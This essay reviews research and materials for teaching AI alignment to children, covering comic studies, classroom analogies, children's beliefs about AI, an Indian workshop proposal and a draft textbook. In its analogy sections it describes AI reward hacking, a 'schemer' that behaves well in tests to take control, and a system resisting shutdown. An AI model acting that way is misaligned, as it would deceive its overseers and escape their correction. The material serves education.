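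The questions were not a good test of knowledge, however. Readers rated how much they agreed with statements such as that algorithms may be biased, and people can agree with that without being able to explain it. Another statement was that AI can be used in the justice system. A reader persuaded by the comic that AI should be kept out of the courts might well agree less, and Yi would count that as a loss of knowledge. These readers also knew a good deal already, so their scores had less room to rise than a twelve-year-old's would.

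Yi nevertheless concludes that the comic successfully conveyed the ideas of algorithmic bias and the "black box" problem, which is that people often cannot explain how an AI system reached a decision. In the group of 50, strong agreement that the black box problem exists rose from 34% to 44%, a net change of five people. Strong agreement that algorithms may be biased rose from 32% to 40%, a net change of four, but the number who were neutral about bias also rose, from one to seven. Yi suggests that comics may also help people with weaker English, because those readers gained the most, but there were only twelve of them and their gain could easily have been chance.

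In Yi's study, readers gave an average of 3.84 out of 5 to the statement that they now knew more about the risks of AI, although their scores on the three questions had hardly changed. Yi treats this rating as good news, and it may be the most useful result for schools. Readers may have learned things that the three questions didn't cover. Or people who have just read a story about AI may feel better informed whether or not they are, in which case the same may be true of the 89% of Experience AI pupils who said they understood AI better.

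Yi found a lack of research on comics about the social and ethical risks of AI. Studies of comics on other subjects provide the closest evidence on children, and better comparisons of comics with ordinary text.

### Codes, fish and climate charts

The closest study in age and subject is about computer security. Wusylko, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Using a comic book to engage students in a cryptology and cybersecurity curriculum*, surveyed 138 American children in grades 3 to 5 (roughly eight to eleven years old). The children, from 11 after-school programmes, had spent six to ten weeks on the course. In the comic, a tablet sucks three girls into a "cyberworld", and they have to break codes to escape.

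The comic repeatedly stops at a point where the characters need help. In one episode, they find a locked box and a note containing personal details about its owner. The children use the details to guess the combination, and the comic explains only afterwards that security experts call this social engineering, which means gaining access to a computer system by manipulating people or exploiting what they reveal. A teacher could use Case's strip in the same way by covering the last panel and asking pupils what the robot will do.

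On a five-point scale, the children gave an average of 4.33 to the statement that they enjoyed reading the comic and 4.03 to the statement that they had helped the characters. The lowest of the eight averages, 3.60, was for the statement that the story had helped them understand the activities, the item closest to a measure of learning. Several children also found the speech bubbles hard to follow at first, so a comic isn't necessarily easier to read than a page of text.

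Wusylko and colleagues did not test what the children had learned or compare them with children who took the course without the comic. They interviewed seven children, some of whom credited the comic with things they had done in the app. One boy, for example, explained how to use a cipher that the comic had introduced only by name and symbols. Children's own accounts are therefore not a reliable measure of what a comic taught them.

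Wusylko and colleagues describe one experiment with children that did have a proper comparison. In 2020, Günbaş gave some children aged about ten maths problems inside animated cartoon stories, while others got the same problems in written stories or with no story. Only the cartoon group improved significantly. The result makes it plausible that pictures can help children learn as well as make a lesson pleasant, although animated cartoons are not comics and solving a maths problem is very different from understanding alignment.

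*Fin-tastic Fish Science*, by Wayne, Kaller and colleagues, compares a comic with ordinary text more carefully, though its readers were undergraduates. At Louisiana State University, 244 students who were not majoring in biology completed the study. Each was randomly assigned a comic about bullying among fish, the journal article Wayne had based it on, a short news-style summary, or nothing to read. All the students answered the same 14 questions about the science before and after the week allowed for reading.

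Wayne and colleagues measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that students achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

A student who went from 6 to 10 right answers out of 14, for example, would have a gain of 4 / 8 = 0.5.

| Group | Students | Most common reading time | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic | 55 | 10–30 minutes | 0.45 |
| Journal article | 53 | 30–60 minutes | 0.42 |
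| Summary | 68 | 1–10 minutes | 0.19 |
| Nothing to read | 68 | None | −0.08 |

The comic and the article both did significantly better than no text. The three texts did not differ significantly from one another, so Wayne and colleagues go too far in concluding that comics teach more than summaries. The comic may well be better than the summary, since its result (0.45) was more than twice the summary's (0.19). But its readers also spent longer on it, and a longer summary might have done as well.

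The study found no difference between the comic and the article, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. With 244 students, the gap between the comic and nothing should have produced a much smaller p-value than the reported 0.017. The published figures fit an analysis that compared the groups' average gains on the 14 questions instead of comparing individual students. If the study used that analysis, it was less sensitive than its size suggests and could have missed a fairly large difference.

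The comic's clearest advantage was that students who received it were significantly less likely to say they hadn't finished. Wayne and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Spiegel and others, in which high school students who read comics about viruses were five times as likely to continue reading about the subject as those who read an equivalent essay. Teenagers read a guide like Case's in their own time and can stop whenever they like, so keeping them reading may matter more than a few extra points on a test.

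*Data Comics for Education* (2026), by Shan, Echeverria and colleagues, reports a much larger benefit. They showed 60 university students two ordinary charts and two "data comics", which present figures as a story in panels. The topics included energy and climate change. They randomly assigned which data each student saw in which form. After a correction for guessing, the median score was 0.75 with the comics (six or seven right answers out of eight) and 0.33 with the charts (four out of eight).

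Most of the difference came from questions that required students to interpret the data. The median student got one in four of these right with the charts, which is what guessing would produce, and three in four with the comics. Students who were good at reading charts benefited about as much as those who were not.

But the comics had titles, notes and highlights that pointed out the main findings, which the researchers had chosen before drawing anything. Some of the benefit probably came from telling students what to notice, which a label on an ordinary chart could also have done. Shan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gómez Ortega and others, which found that data comics were more engaging than annotated charts but found no significant difference in accuracy or recall.

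A school could use the same kind of comparison to test whether the drawings in Case's strip add anything. It could randomly give each pupil the strip, a paragraph telling the same story, or an unrelated comic. A week later, every pupil would read about a delivery company that rewards its drivers only for speed, and explain what might go wrong. Pupils in the same class could receive different sheets, so the school would not have to assign whole classes and would need groups only about as large as those in the after-school course example.

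## Analogies, stories and puzzles that explain how AI goes wrong

Case's cleaning robot is an analogy. Readers who have never trained an AI system can use what they know about tidy houses to understand a badly chosen goal. Most explanations of alignment for beginners use similar comparisons, because pupils cannot watch a real system being trained. Psychologists have studied how such comparisons teach and how they mislead for more than forty years.

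### How an analogy teaches

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, explains analogy with the comparison of a hydrogen atom to the solar system. A listener matches the nucleus to the sun and the electron to a planet, then carries over the relations between them, so the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun. The listener drops the features of single objects, such as the sun's yellow colour. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is heavier and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass helps explain the orbit, so only that carries over to the atom.

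A learner can still carry over the wrong features of an analogy. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Mental Models of Electricity*, gave circuit problems to 36 high school and college students who knew little physics. Seven of them consistently pictured electricity as flowing water, and eight as a moving crowd. The water group did better on combinations of batteries, which behave like water tanks, and the crowd group did better on resistors, which behave like gates. People who think of water often see two resistors side by side as two obstacles and predict less current. The current actually rises, just as a crowd gets through two gates faster than one. With only fifteen people the result is borderline (p ≈ .05), but it fits the idea that each analogy leads to its own mistakes. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, propose using several analogies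 for one idea to counter this.

Gray and Holyoak (2021), in *Teaching by Analogy*, advise teachers to start from something pupils know well and to explain fully how the parts correspond. Biology teachers often compare a cell to a restaurant kitchen, with the cooks as ribosomes and the dishes as proteins. The comparison does not explain how cells divide, but it is still useful if the teacher recognises where it fails.

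Explaining an analogy matters because people often don't notice that a story they have just read applies to a problem. In a 1980 experiment that Gray and Holyoak describe, college students had to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. About 10% of students found this solution unaided. About 40% found it when they had just read about a general who split up an army to attack a fortress along several roads, and the total rose to about 70% after a hint that the story might help.

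According to Gray and Holyoak, studies mostly find that analogies improve learning, but pupils with weaker working memory may benefit less, and in some studies analogies seem to have harmed less able students. Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that even toddlers can match relations, but young children often attend to eye-catching objects instead. After a lesson on alignment, a seven-year-old may therefore remember the robot in the story better than the idea it was meant to explain.

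### Ten toys and a blanket

A class can act out this invented example without computers. The teacher scatters ten toys on the floor and asks a pupil to play a robot that earns one point for each toy that is no longer visible. The robot can score ten points by putting the toys away in a box, which takes ten minutes, or by throwing a blanket over them, which takes ten seconds.

| In the classroom | In the training of an AI system |
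|---|---|
| The teacher wants the toys put away | What the developers intend |
| One point for each toy no longer visible | The score that the developers chose |
| Putting the toys in the box | The behaviour they had in mind |
| Throwing the blanket | Behaviour that scores as well without doing the job |
| The rule doesn't mention the box | Goal misspecification |

With unlimited time, both methods earn the same score. In a one-minute round, the blanket scores higher, because the robot can either put away one toy for one point or cover all ten for ten points. A time limit is a fair addition to the game, since many training methods value early points more than late ones.

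Pupils can then try to repair the rule. If they offer a point each time a toy goes into the box, the robot can earn more points by repeatedly taking the same toy out and putting it back. Noah Wilson, who has tested explanations of AI risk on adults, uses a similar real case: an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly. The class could fix this fault in the toy rule by counting only the toys in the box at the end, then look for another.

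The analogy fails in several places, most importantly in the pupil's motives. A child who throws the blanket knows what the teacher meant and is being lazy or funny. An AI system can do the equivalent without any such thought, because training makes high-scoring actions more common. The teacher could show this by replacing the pupil's decision with four cards: "box", "blanket", "push toys under a desk one by one" and "sit still". The class plays every card for a minute and adds a copy of any card that scored more than five. Only the blanket does, so the number of blanket cards doubles each round. After three rounds, 8 of the 11 cards are blankets, although nobody decided to cheat.

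The game also makes the problem look easy to fix. Anyone can lift the blanket, and the robot doesn't hide it or resist. The teacher can also rewrite one short rule, but developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of many answers, so there may be no single rule to correct.

A second example would help pupils look beyond the toys to the underlying pattern. In a study that Gentner describes, people had to argue for something by comparing it to a film they had seen. They used the relevant film 70% of the time when the situation resembled it on the surface, but only 30% of the time when it shared mainly the underlying pattern. *The Genie in the Bottle*, a draft introduction to alignment posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a company that pays its sales staff bonuses for hitting quarterly targets, which the staff then game at the company's expense. This example is suitable for teenagers.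 Pupils could add a column for the company to the table and fill it in themselves. Their answers would also show the teacher who had understood the relations and who had only enjoyed the detail about the blanket.

### A genie, a travelling robot and a child with a company

In *The Genie in the Bottle*, the genie grants wishes literally, and the wisher needs the third wish to undo the first two. The article warns that people may get only one wish with advanced AI. Children already know stories like this, and they quickly grasp that what you ask for can differ from what you want. They also see why it matters whether you can take a wish back.

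But the genie in such stories often understands the wish and twists it out of spite, so a child may conclude that the danger is a malicious machine. The story also suggests that careful wording would solve the problem. Pupils who use chatbots may object, as they might to Case's strip, that AI no longer takes requests so literally. The "one wish" is also misleading for current systems, which developers test and retrain many times. It applies only to a system so capable that people could no longer correct it.

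A story for much younger children is closer to how developers train AI. In it, a clever little robot begins with only a mess in its head. It walks around the world picking up pieces of knowledge and staring at them, and each piece straightens out a tiny bit of the mess. After a very long time it can talk and do jobs, and the company that made it becomes rich. The people who produced the knowledge ask for a share, but the company refuses because it wants to be richer than everyone else.

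This story explains well how a machine learns slowly from examples, and why people argue about who should profit from that learning. It isn't about alignment, since the robot does its job well and the quarrel is between people. A five-year-old could also reasonably decide that the robot was the thief, because the story has it taking the knowledge without permission, when in reality people at AI companies choose and copy the data.

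Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, offers a closer analogy for the worry about alignment. An eight-year-old with no trusted adult to ask for advice inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. A "saint" would serve the child's real interests. A "sycophant" would do whatever wins approval in the short term. A "schemer" would behave well in the interview to get control of the company and use it for other ends. All three might pass any test an eight-year-old could invent.

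The child stands for the people training the system, and the interview for training, in which people reward behaviour they can see but can't check the reasons for it. Unlike the toys, the analogy includes an agent more capable than the person judging it. It also explains why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence. But the applicants arrive with their characters already formed, while training shapes a system's behaviour. They are also human, so readers may supply greed or ambition that an AI system may not have. And the child makes one decision alone, whereas developers can test a system repeatedly, release it gradually, study its internal workings and use other AI systems to check it. Those methods are imperfect, but pupils who hear only Cotra's version might think nobody has tried them.

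For a younger class, the teacher could replace hiring a chief executive with choosing a babysitter, which is more familiar to children. The sycophant praises every drawing and allows ice cream for dinner. The schemer is nice only until the parents leave. Most nine-year-olds could explain why a five-minute chat would not be enough to tell either of them from a good babysitter.

### Concern after a three-minute article

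Wilson tested a short article based on Cotra's analogy in a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person read one of four texts, assigned at random. The other three covered experts' warnings, AI systems that interpret goals literally (with the genie and King Midas as examples), and a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Reading took about three minutes on average.

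Each text had 25 readers. Afterwards, 13 of the 25 who had read Cotra's analogy (52%) said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. With a group this small, the figure for similar readers could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Five of the 25 were Wilson's friends or relatives, who may have wanted to be encouraging.

Wilson asked people how the reading had changed their concern, without measuring concern beforehand or giving anyone an unrelated text. Across all four texts, 79% reported more concern, and Wilson concludes that short explanations have a moderate effect, citing an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f). But that figure measures how much the four groups differed from one another, not how much reading changed people's concern. The gradual loss-of-control story had the highest average and the text with the genie the lowest, but the differences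 between the texts could easily be due to chance (p = .179), so they aren't a good reason for a teacher to choose one text over another.

Schools need to know whether pupils understand an analogy, and even a perfect version of this study would not show that, because Wilson measured concern. A reader who pictured AI as a human con artist might be very concerned but have completely misunderstood the analogy. Concern was a sensible thing for Wilson to measure, since the aim was to find messages that could help build a mass movement. A teacher could test understanding with a new case, such as a homework app that pupils rate highly because it marks every essay as excellent. Pupils would say which of Cotra's three candidates the app most resembles and what its makers could do about the problem.

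### Whether to say that AI "wants" things

All these stories give a machine, or whoever stands in for one, something like wishes. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI isn't just robots* advises adults to avoid this when talking to young children. They should avoid calling a device "he" or "she", use the word "computer" instead of a human name where possible, and never say that the device hates or is ignoring them. If a child says, "Alexa told me a joke at the weekend — she's funny!", the adult might reply that they love using computers to find new jokes, and ask what the joke was.

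The foundation's reason is that a child who thinks of a device as a person will make assumptions about what it knows and whether it is good, and will trust it accordingly. The argument is strong when the device is a speaker in a bedroom or an app that offers friendship. Human-like language can also shift blame from a company to its product, as in the story of the little robot that took knowledge without asking, and make it harder for a child to see whom to complain to.

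A reader objected in a comment under the article that most people who tell jokes also got them from someone else. A foundation staff member replied that people, unlike AI systems, understand what they are saying and mean something by it. Philosophers could dispute this, but a lesson on alignment doesn't depend on who is right.

The argument for saying that an AI "wants" things is that it helps people predict what the AI will do. Someone playing chess against a computer can anticipate its moves better by thinking that it wants their queen, whatever is going on inside it. The same shorthand helps explain why an advanced system might resist being switched off. Wilson writes in one text that it would do so "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal". A pupil who knows only that AI "uses data to make predictions" would find that behaviour baffling. Stories also need characters,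 and children are more likely to follow a story about an AI that wants something than one about adjusting numerical weights.

Avoiding human-like language can itself cause misunderstanding. The Raspberry Pi Foundation suggests remembering that a computer is "only 'helpful' because it was told to be". A child could take this to mean that AI does only what its makers tell it, so a misspecified goal could never lead to surprises. However, the foundation explains elsewhere in the article that AI makes predictions from data and can be wrong. Other parts of the article are outdated, including the suggestion that a chatbot's first attempt at describing a fairy-tale forest "probably wouldn't make much sense".

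The foundation's advice seems right for everyday talk with small children about speakers and chatbots. In a lesson on alignment, a teacher can reasonably say that the robot wants points, as long as pupils can explain when asked that training has made actions that earn points more common. Pupils who can't explain this have probably learned a story about a naughty robot.

### What children think AI does

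The best choice of words also depends on what pupils already believe. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) studied these beliefs using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which researchers use to test AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

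The researchers began with eight children aged 7 to 14, who spent part of a 90-minute session solving puzzles and then designed some they thought would defeat AI. A seven-year-old asked for a circle made only of squares, expecting AI to insist on a perfectly round one. An eight-year-old wrote a riddle about escaping from a box with a baseball bat (you swing and miss three times, and you're out) and was sure AI wouldn't get the joke.

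They then ran a stall at a university open day, where 106 children in grades 3 to 8, roughly 8 to 14 years old, tried at least two puzzles each. Afterwards the children wrote down whether they thought AI could solve the puzzles and, if so, how. Two researchers sorted the answers into three groups.

| How the child thought AI would do it | Children | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It learns patterns from data ("inductive") | 38 | "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn" |
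| It applies rules or information that people give it ("deductive") | 34 | "they are coded to be able to" |
| It is simply clever ("inherent") | 34 | "they are really smart" |

Older children were more likely to mention patterns and data, and none of the 21 children in grades 7 and 8 gave the "simply clever" answer. The belief may still exist at that age but be rare. If one in ten children held it, a group of 21 would include none of them about 11% of the time. Dangol and colleagues found no significant link between children's answers and the kinds of AI they had used, which suggests that having a chatbot at home doesn't teach a child how it works.

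The children had chosen to visit a puzzle stall at a science event in one American city, so other children may know less. A single written sentence is also weak evidence of what a child believes, especially if the child was in a hurry to get back to the puzzles. But hardly any of the answers that Dangol and colleagues quote mention anything like a score. They point out that developers train modern reasoning models partly by rewarding them for solving problems, which neither learning from data nor following a program captures. This gap matters for lessons on alignment because pupils need the idea of a score, which the toy game introduces, to understand goal misspecification.

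### Puzzles that AI used to get wrong

A companion study, *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), let children watch AI fail. The researchers built a web game called AI Puzzlers from twelve ARC puzzles and tried it with 21 children aged 6 to 11 in two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp. The children belonged to a university group that designs technology with adults, and the eight children in the other study were recruited from the same group.

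In the first session the children solved a puzzle, predicted whether AI could solve it, and pressed a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o try. Most expected it to succeed, and one child's reason was that AI "kind of knows everything". They burst out laughing when it produced nonsense. The answers were pictures, so even children who could not yet read fluently saw the mistakes at once.

The children could also ask the model for an explanation and compare it with the picture. In one case, the explanation described a teal frame on a grid whose corners had been left white. A boy thought the explanation was right and only the picture was wrong, but an eleven-year-old girl noticed that a frame with white corners would not be a frame. When the model's second attempt at a puzzle was better than its first, the same group thought it was learning, but then they saw that the third was worse.

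In the second session the children typed hints. One group began with "Make a pattern of gray and a different color", then specified that the colours should alternate, that the background should be white, and finally which colours to use. The model kept missing something, and one girl told it, "I am so done with you, AI."

Dangol and colleagues analysed what the children said and did in 927 minutes of video, but did not test them before and after or compare them with other children. The study shows that children this young can find and discuss AI's errors when two adults help each small group, but not that they would question a chatbot's answers to their history homework the following week. Some may have learned to distrust AI too much, since one boy concluded that it "is stupid" and only "gets lucky".

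That conclusion was already out of date when the study appeared in June 2025. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the original ARC test, but OpenAI's o3 reached between 75.7% and 87.5% in December 2024, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The current version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, has interactive games whose rules players must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best score as 99.9%, in a setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning. In one such run it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Teachers who want to show a class AI failing at grid puzzles now have to find an old model, and should tell the pupils that it is old.

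Solving a problem first, then checking AI's answer against its explanation, would still work with other material. But GPT-4o failed these puzzles because it lacked the skill, and a better model gets them right. With goal misspecification, more skill can instead make the problem worse, as with Case's cleaning robot. Pupils could see the difference by giving the toy-tidying robot a new ability, such as switching off the classroom lights, which would hide all ten toys in a second.

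## Workshops and courses meant to draw schoolchildren into AI safety

Most people who explain alignment to children would be satisfied if the children understood it. A few also hope that some of the children will grow up to work on the problem, and they plan their lessons as a first step towards that career. Two of them, an Indian workshop organiser and a Russian-speaking author, have publicly explained why they want to start so early, and readers have questioned their reasoning.

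### An hour, a daily session and a national contest

*Inspiring India’s Middle‑Schoolers to pursue AI Safety, Governance, and X‑Risk Work* is an application on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. In it, Aashka Patel, who directs the Indian education charity EduHelp and also makes AI safety comics, sets out a plan for pupils in grades 6 to 8, mostly aged 11 to 14.

A whole class first attends a 60-minute workshop, where they hear about the risks of AI and see a trailer for a contest. Pupils who want more then join daily 30-minute sessions, online or in a school period, where they explain ideas such as alignment to one another. Each session ends with a practical tip, such as how to spot a chatbot's invented facts, and an open problem to think about before the next one. These problems include how to encode human values in an AI system and who controls AI once it is more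 capable than its designers. The contest would run from school level to a national final, like the science olympiads and quiz shows that Indian schools already enter.

Patel wants to reach pupils before they encounter AI products. She argues that Indian teenagers who discover AI early are soon drawn to start-ups and the prestige of building the next big tool, before anyone tells them about alignment. She also thinks thirteen-year-olds have had less time than adults to decide that a problem is someone else's responsibility, and will tell their parents what they learn.

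This is a reasonable guess about teenagers, but starting earlier also leaves more years for the interest to fade. The workshops could even lead children towards building AI products rather than working on safety. A child who comes home excited about AI and eager to win the AI Championship might later join a start-up. Patel lists the pull of building products as a risk to the project, but she does not list the possibility that her workshops might add to it.

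Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a standard AI textbook, commented under the application that bringing ethics and safety into AI education as early as possible is "a great idea". He argued that an AI system that harms people is either badly made or badly used, so safety is part of being good at AI. One of Patel's supporters took the comment as grounds for full confidence in the project. But Russell did not discuss whether an hour-long workshop changes anyone's career. His argument also fits poorly with a plan to win pupils away from building AI, because if safety is part of the skill, a school could teach the two together.

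### What the pilot found

Patel has finished a pilot she calls Phase 0, in which she gave ten workshops to more than 300 pupils at schools in two cities in Gujarat. She paid for printing and food out of her savings. She reports that nine in ten pupils were interested in the daily sessions and the contest, that seven in ten schools offered half an hour a day for the sessions in the next school year, and that pupils' "confidence rates" rose by more than 65%.

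The schools did not allow the daily sessions to start because final exams were close, so the nine-in-ten figure measures stated interest, not attendance. The schools' offer of half an hour a day for ten weeks would be stronger evidence if they kept it, because it comes to 25 hours, not much less than the whole of DAILy. The new school year has since begun, so Patel could now report how many schools kept the offer.

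Patel does not give the question, the number of pupils who answered or the scores, so the rise in confidence could mean several things. For example, the average rating might have risen from 2 to 3.3 out of 5, or the share of confident pupils might have risen from 20% to 33%, or from 20% to 85%.

The other evidence is testimonials. One seventh-grader heard about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, in the workshop and looked it up at home, which is a small piece of behaviour and more interesting than a rating. But the testimonials change between versions of the application. In the earlier version, Manifund's *AI Championship*, a school principal says this was the first AI programme after which teachers asked when it would happen again. In the later version, the principal says it was the first after which parents asked how their child could continue. Both may be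 true, but a count of how many teachers or parents asked would be much better evidence than edited quotations.

When a commenter asked for participation figures, Patel answered that there was "not much quantitative data" from the pilot and that she would try to publish some from the next phase. That phase, Phase 1, is meant to bring 50 workshops to 1,500 pupils in ten cities. AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects, supported it in about July 2026. Patel had asked for the money by April so that she could use the May and June holidays. The delay may explain why the project's Manifund page still showed no results at the start of December.

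The pilot took place in schools, where whole classes attended. Phase 1 uses private venues during holidays, so it will probably attract children who are already keen, or whose parents are. A 90% sign-up rate among them would not confirm the pilot's 90%. The number still attending the online sessions after a month would be a better measure. Patel also plans to track the quality of pupils' reasoning from session to session. This could become the project's best evidence if someone marks the answers without knowing which came first.

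### The cost of one future researcher

The application includes an estimate of how many careers the money would buy. It assumes that 90% of the 1,500 pupils sign up for the daily sessions and that 1% of those go on to work in AI safety:

1,500 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 13.5

Patel rounds 13.5 to 14 and gives the cost as $9,357 for each "Neel Nanda discovered at middle school", referring to a well-known interpretability researcher. But the budget is $149,824, and dividing it by 13.5 gives about $11,100.

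The lower figure is probably left over from another draft, since Patel says she revised the numbers several times after talking to funders. An earlier draft, with a budget of $318,990, put the cost at $12,363 per person. This is the $173,090 for workshops, travel and communications divided by 14, and it leaves out staff and overheads. The whole budget would have come to about $23,600 per person. So the cost has more than halved between drafts, although the numbers of workshops and pupils and the assumed 1% stayed the same.

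Patel offers no evidence for the 1% figure, which matters much more than correcting the division. The table keeps the budget at $149,824 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | People added to the field | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| As in the application | 13.5 | $11,100 |
| Only 30% of pupils join the sessions | 4.5 | $33,300 |
| Half of those who enter would have done so anyway | 6.75 | $22,200 |
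| One in 1,000 enters, instead of one in 100 | 1.35 | $111,000 |
| One in 10,000 enters | 0.135 | $1.1 million |

Patel's "worst case" is quite optimistic, since it is possible that no pupils enter the field. Nearly the whole class signs up in her version, so the 1% applies to almost everyone, and about one in 111 ordinary middle-school pupils would have to end up in a small, specialised field.

Nobody can check the figure soon, since a thirteen-year-old who attended in 2026 would finish a four-year degree in about 2035. Even then, the pilot's 300 pupils would be too few to settle the question. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them entered the field.

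Programmes for adults provide little evidence for estimating the missing number. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. One of the 17 is BlueDot Impact, whose courses Patel wants her pupils to take next. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles or explain how it counted them. If that rate were right and held for Patel's pupils, 54 of the 1,350 would have to complete a BlueDot course to produce her 13.5 careers. Patel could count course completions years before anyone could count the careers.

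Patel also compares her cost with the $15,000 stipend that MATS, an AI safety research programme, pays a fellow. MATS fellows are already doing research, whereas Patel's pupil would still need a degree and probably a similar fellowship, and her figure includes the cost of neither.

Neel Nanda commented under the application, "While I'm flattered, I'm not sure I follow the logic here?" Another commenter, Serhat, replied that the proposal mixes up three outcomes: showing interest in AI safety, entering the field, and becoming a researcher of Nanda's standing. Serhat also pointed out the error in the division and described the $11,100 as the cost of a *prospective* entrant.

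Patel apologised to Nanda for the exaggeration and said that the figure was the cost of discovering such people, not of training them. She compared the project to cybersecurity, where she knows of many Indian students who discovered the subject through a school workshop and then pursued it. These stories show that a workshop can lead to a career, but not what percentage of pupils follow that path, because they leave out those who attended the same workshops and chose other careers.

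She also argued that the work is useful even if pupils do become AI builders. An AI researcher once told her that building safety into the first stage of a model's training would reduce its capability too much, and she thinks someone who understood safety more deeply would be more likely to look for another way. She may be right, but the application makes the much stronger claim that every pupil who doesn't choose a safety career becomes a "safety-first AI builder", although most of them will presumably not build AI at all.

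In the earlier version on Manifund, Patel made a more modest claim that fits the evidence better. She wrote that she did not expect to turn eighth-graders into MATS fellows, only to make them easier for the field to reach once they arrived at university. She could test this by asking former pupils and similar classmates at eighteen whether they had heard of alignment and looked for a course on it.

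Some people in the field would object to the schedule even if the percentages were right. A commenter from MATS wrote in response to the audit that artificial general intelligence is probably only a few years away. If so, pupils who graduate in 2035 will be too late to help when help is most needed. The workshops, budgeted at about $100 per pupil, would then have to be justified by what pupils and their families understand now.

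### A textbook that puts safety before skills

The Russian-speaking author who posts as Tapatakt had in mind older pupils, who would start research sooner. Tapatakt wanted to write an introduction to alignment that clever fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds could read and that might encourage them to enter the field. The plan is dated 14 November 2022 on GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong. Tapatakt was also running an after-school course for a few able pupils, partly to find out what they struggled with. The plan assumed that readers would know a little programming but no calculus, and would spend four years at university before starting research, so it left out most current trends in machine learning, which would be out of date by then.

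Tapatakt's reason for teaching safety first is similar to Patel's. Tapatakt argues that people who learn machine learning first come to love it and want to advance it. They pick up a few safety ideas, agree that there may be something in them, and assume that someone will solve the problems later. Tapatakt thinks it is hard to change their minds after that, and described the planned text as a kind of "vaccine". Good technical textbooks already existed, but Tapatakt knew of none that taught beginners to follow AI safety discussions or to see why the obvious solutions might fail.

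The project produced a draft chapter, *AI Safety Textbook Test Chapter Orthogonality Thesis*, which explains four ideas:

- **The orthogonality thesis.** A system can be highly intelligent and have any goals at all. An anthropologist can understand why people made sacrifices to a god without wanting to make one.
- **Goodhart's law.** A measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it. In the chapter's example, a Soviet shoe factory that had to make as many pairs as possible from limited leather produced only children's sandals.
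- **Instrumental convergence.** As Case's guide also explains, staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal.
- **Corrigibility.** A corrigible system lets people switch it off or change its goals, but does not try to make them do so.

The best part is an exercise in which pupils imagine a near-perfect society and choose something it has plenty of, such as happiness. They then invent a terrible society with just as much of it, add a second measure that would rule that society out, and try to invent another terrible society that meets both measures. A pupil might start with a country where everyone is happy because the water is drugged, add freedom of expression, and then imagine a country where people are free to say anything but nobody listens. The exercise teaches goal misspecification through practice and needs no computer.

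*Tapatakt's Shortform* later suggested a comparison for the third idea. You can teach someone the strategy game *Civilization V* for quite a long time without explaining how to win, because the early moves are much the same for most kinds of victory. Many teenagers would grasp this faster than a definition.

No finished textbook seems to have followed the draft chapter, and Tapatakt published no results from the after-school course. Tapatakt's later posts mention translating other people's writing on AI risk into Russian, including online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One discouraging reply came from someone who had translated a long series of LessWrong essays into Slovak. The handful of Slovaks who came to a meet-up had all found the community in other ways. The writer thought translations might still help clever children, who may not read English well yet.

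### When a course becomes indoctrination

The sharpest criticism of the plan was that it listed many beliefs for pupils to leave with and almost no skills. The critic wrote that a prospective pupil might see it as closer to "cult indoctrination" than to a real course. The critic suggested first deciding what pupils should be able to do, such as recognise when a model has merely memorised its training examples or trace how part of a language model works, and then choosing topics to match. The critic also thought clever sixteen-year-olds could manage more than the plan assumed, since at least a dozen at the critic's own ordinary school had known calculus.

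A second critic objected that the topics came from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, in the critic's view, sees every problem as hard and nobody as making progress. The critic recommended drawing on Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and including a wider range of views. Another reader advised Tapatakt to drop decision theory and not to write in the voice of an authority.

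Tapatakt agreed that the course was more about motivation and ideas than technical skill, but intended to say often that people were unsure and that some clever people disagreed, and to include the arguments against the course's views. Tapatakt also planned to post each part for comment before putting the whole text together.

The draft chapter does not keep the promise about caveats very well. It opens by stating that superhuman AI will threaten humanity's existence as soon as anyone creates it, and it names nobody who disagrees. It also moves quickly from what is possible to what is likely. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that a very capable system could have terrible goals. To conclude that it probably will, a pupil also has to believe that training tends to miss the intended goal, that a small miss would be disastrous, and that people would not notice in time. The chapter argues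 for the first two mainly through analogies and jokes, and a sixteen-year-old could easily come away thinking that the thesis had proved all three.

A course is not indoctrination just because it teaches a conclusion before pupils can check it. Children learn that matter is made of atoms long before they could test it. But AI researchers do not agree about how likely a loss of control is in the way that chemists agree about atoms, and a fair course has to tell pupils so. This makes Tapatakt's "vaccine" worrying, because it is supposed to work before pupils have met the opposing view in the words of someone who holds it.

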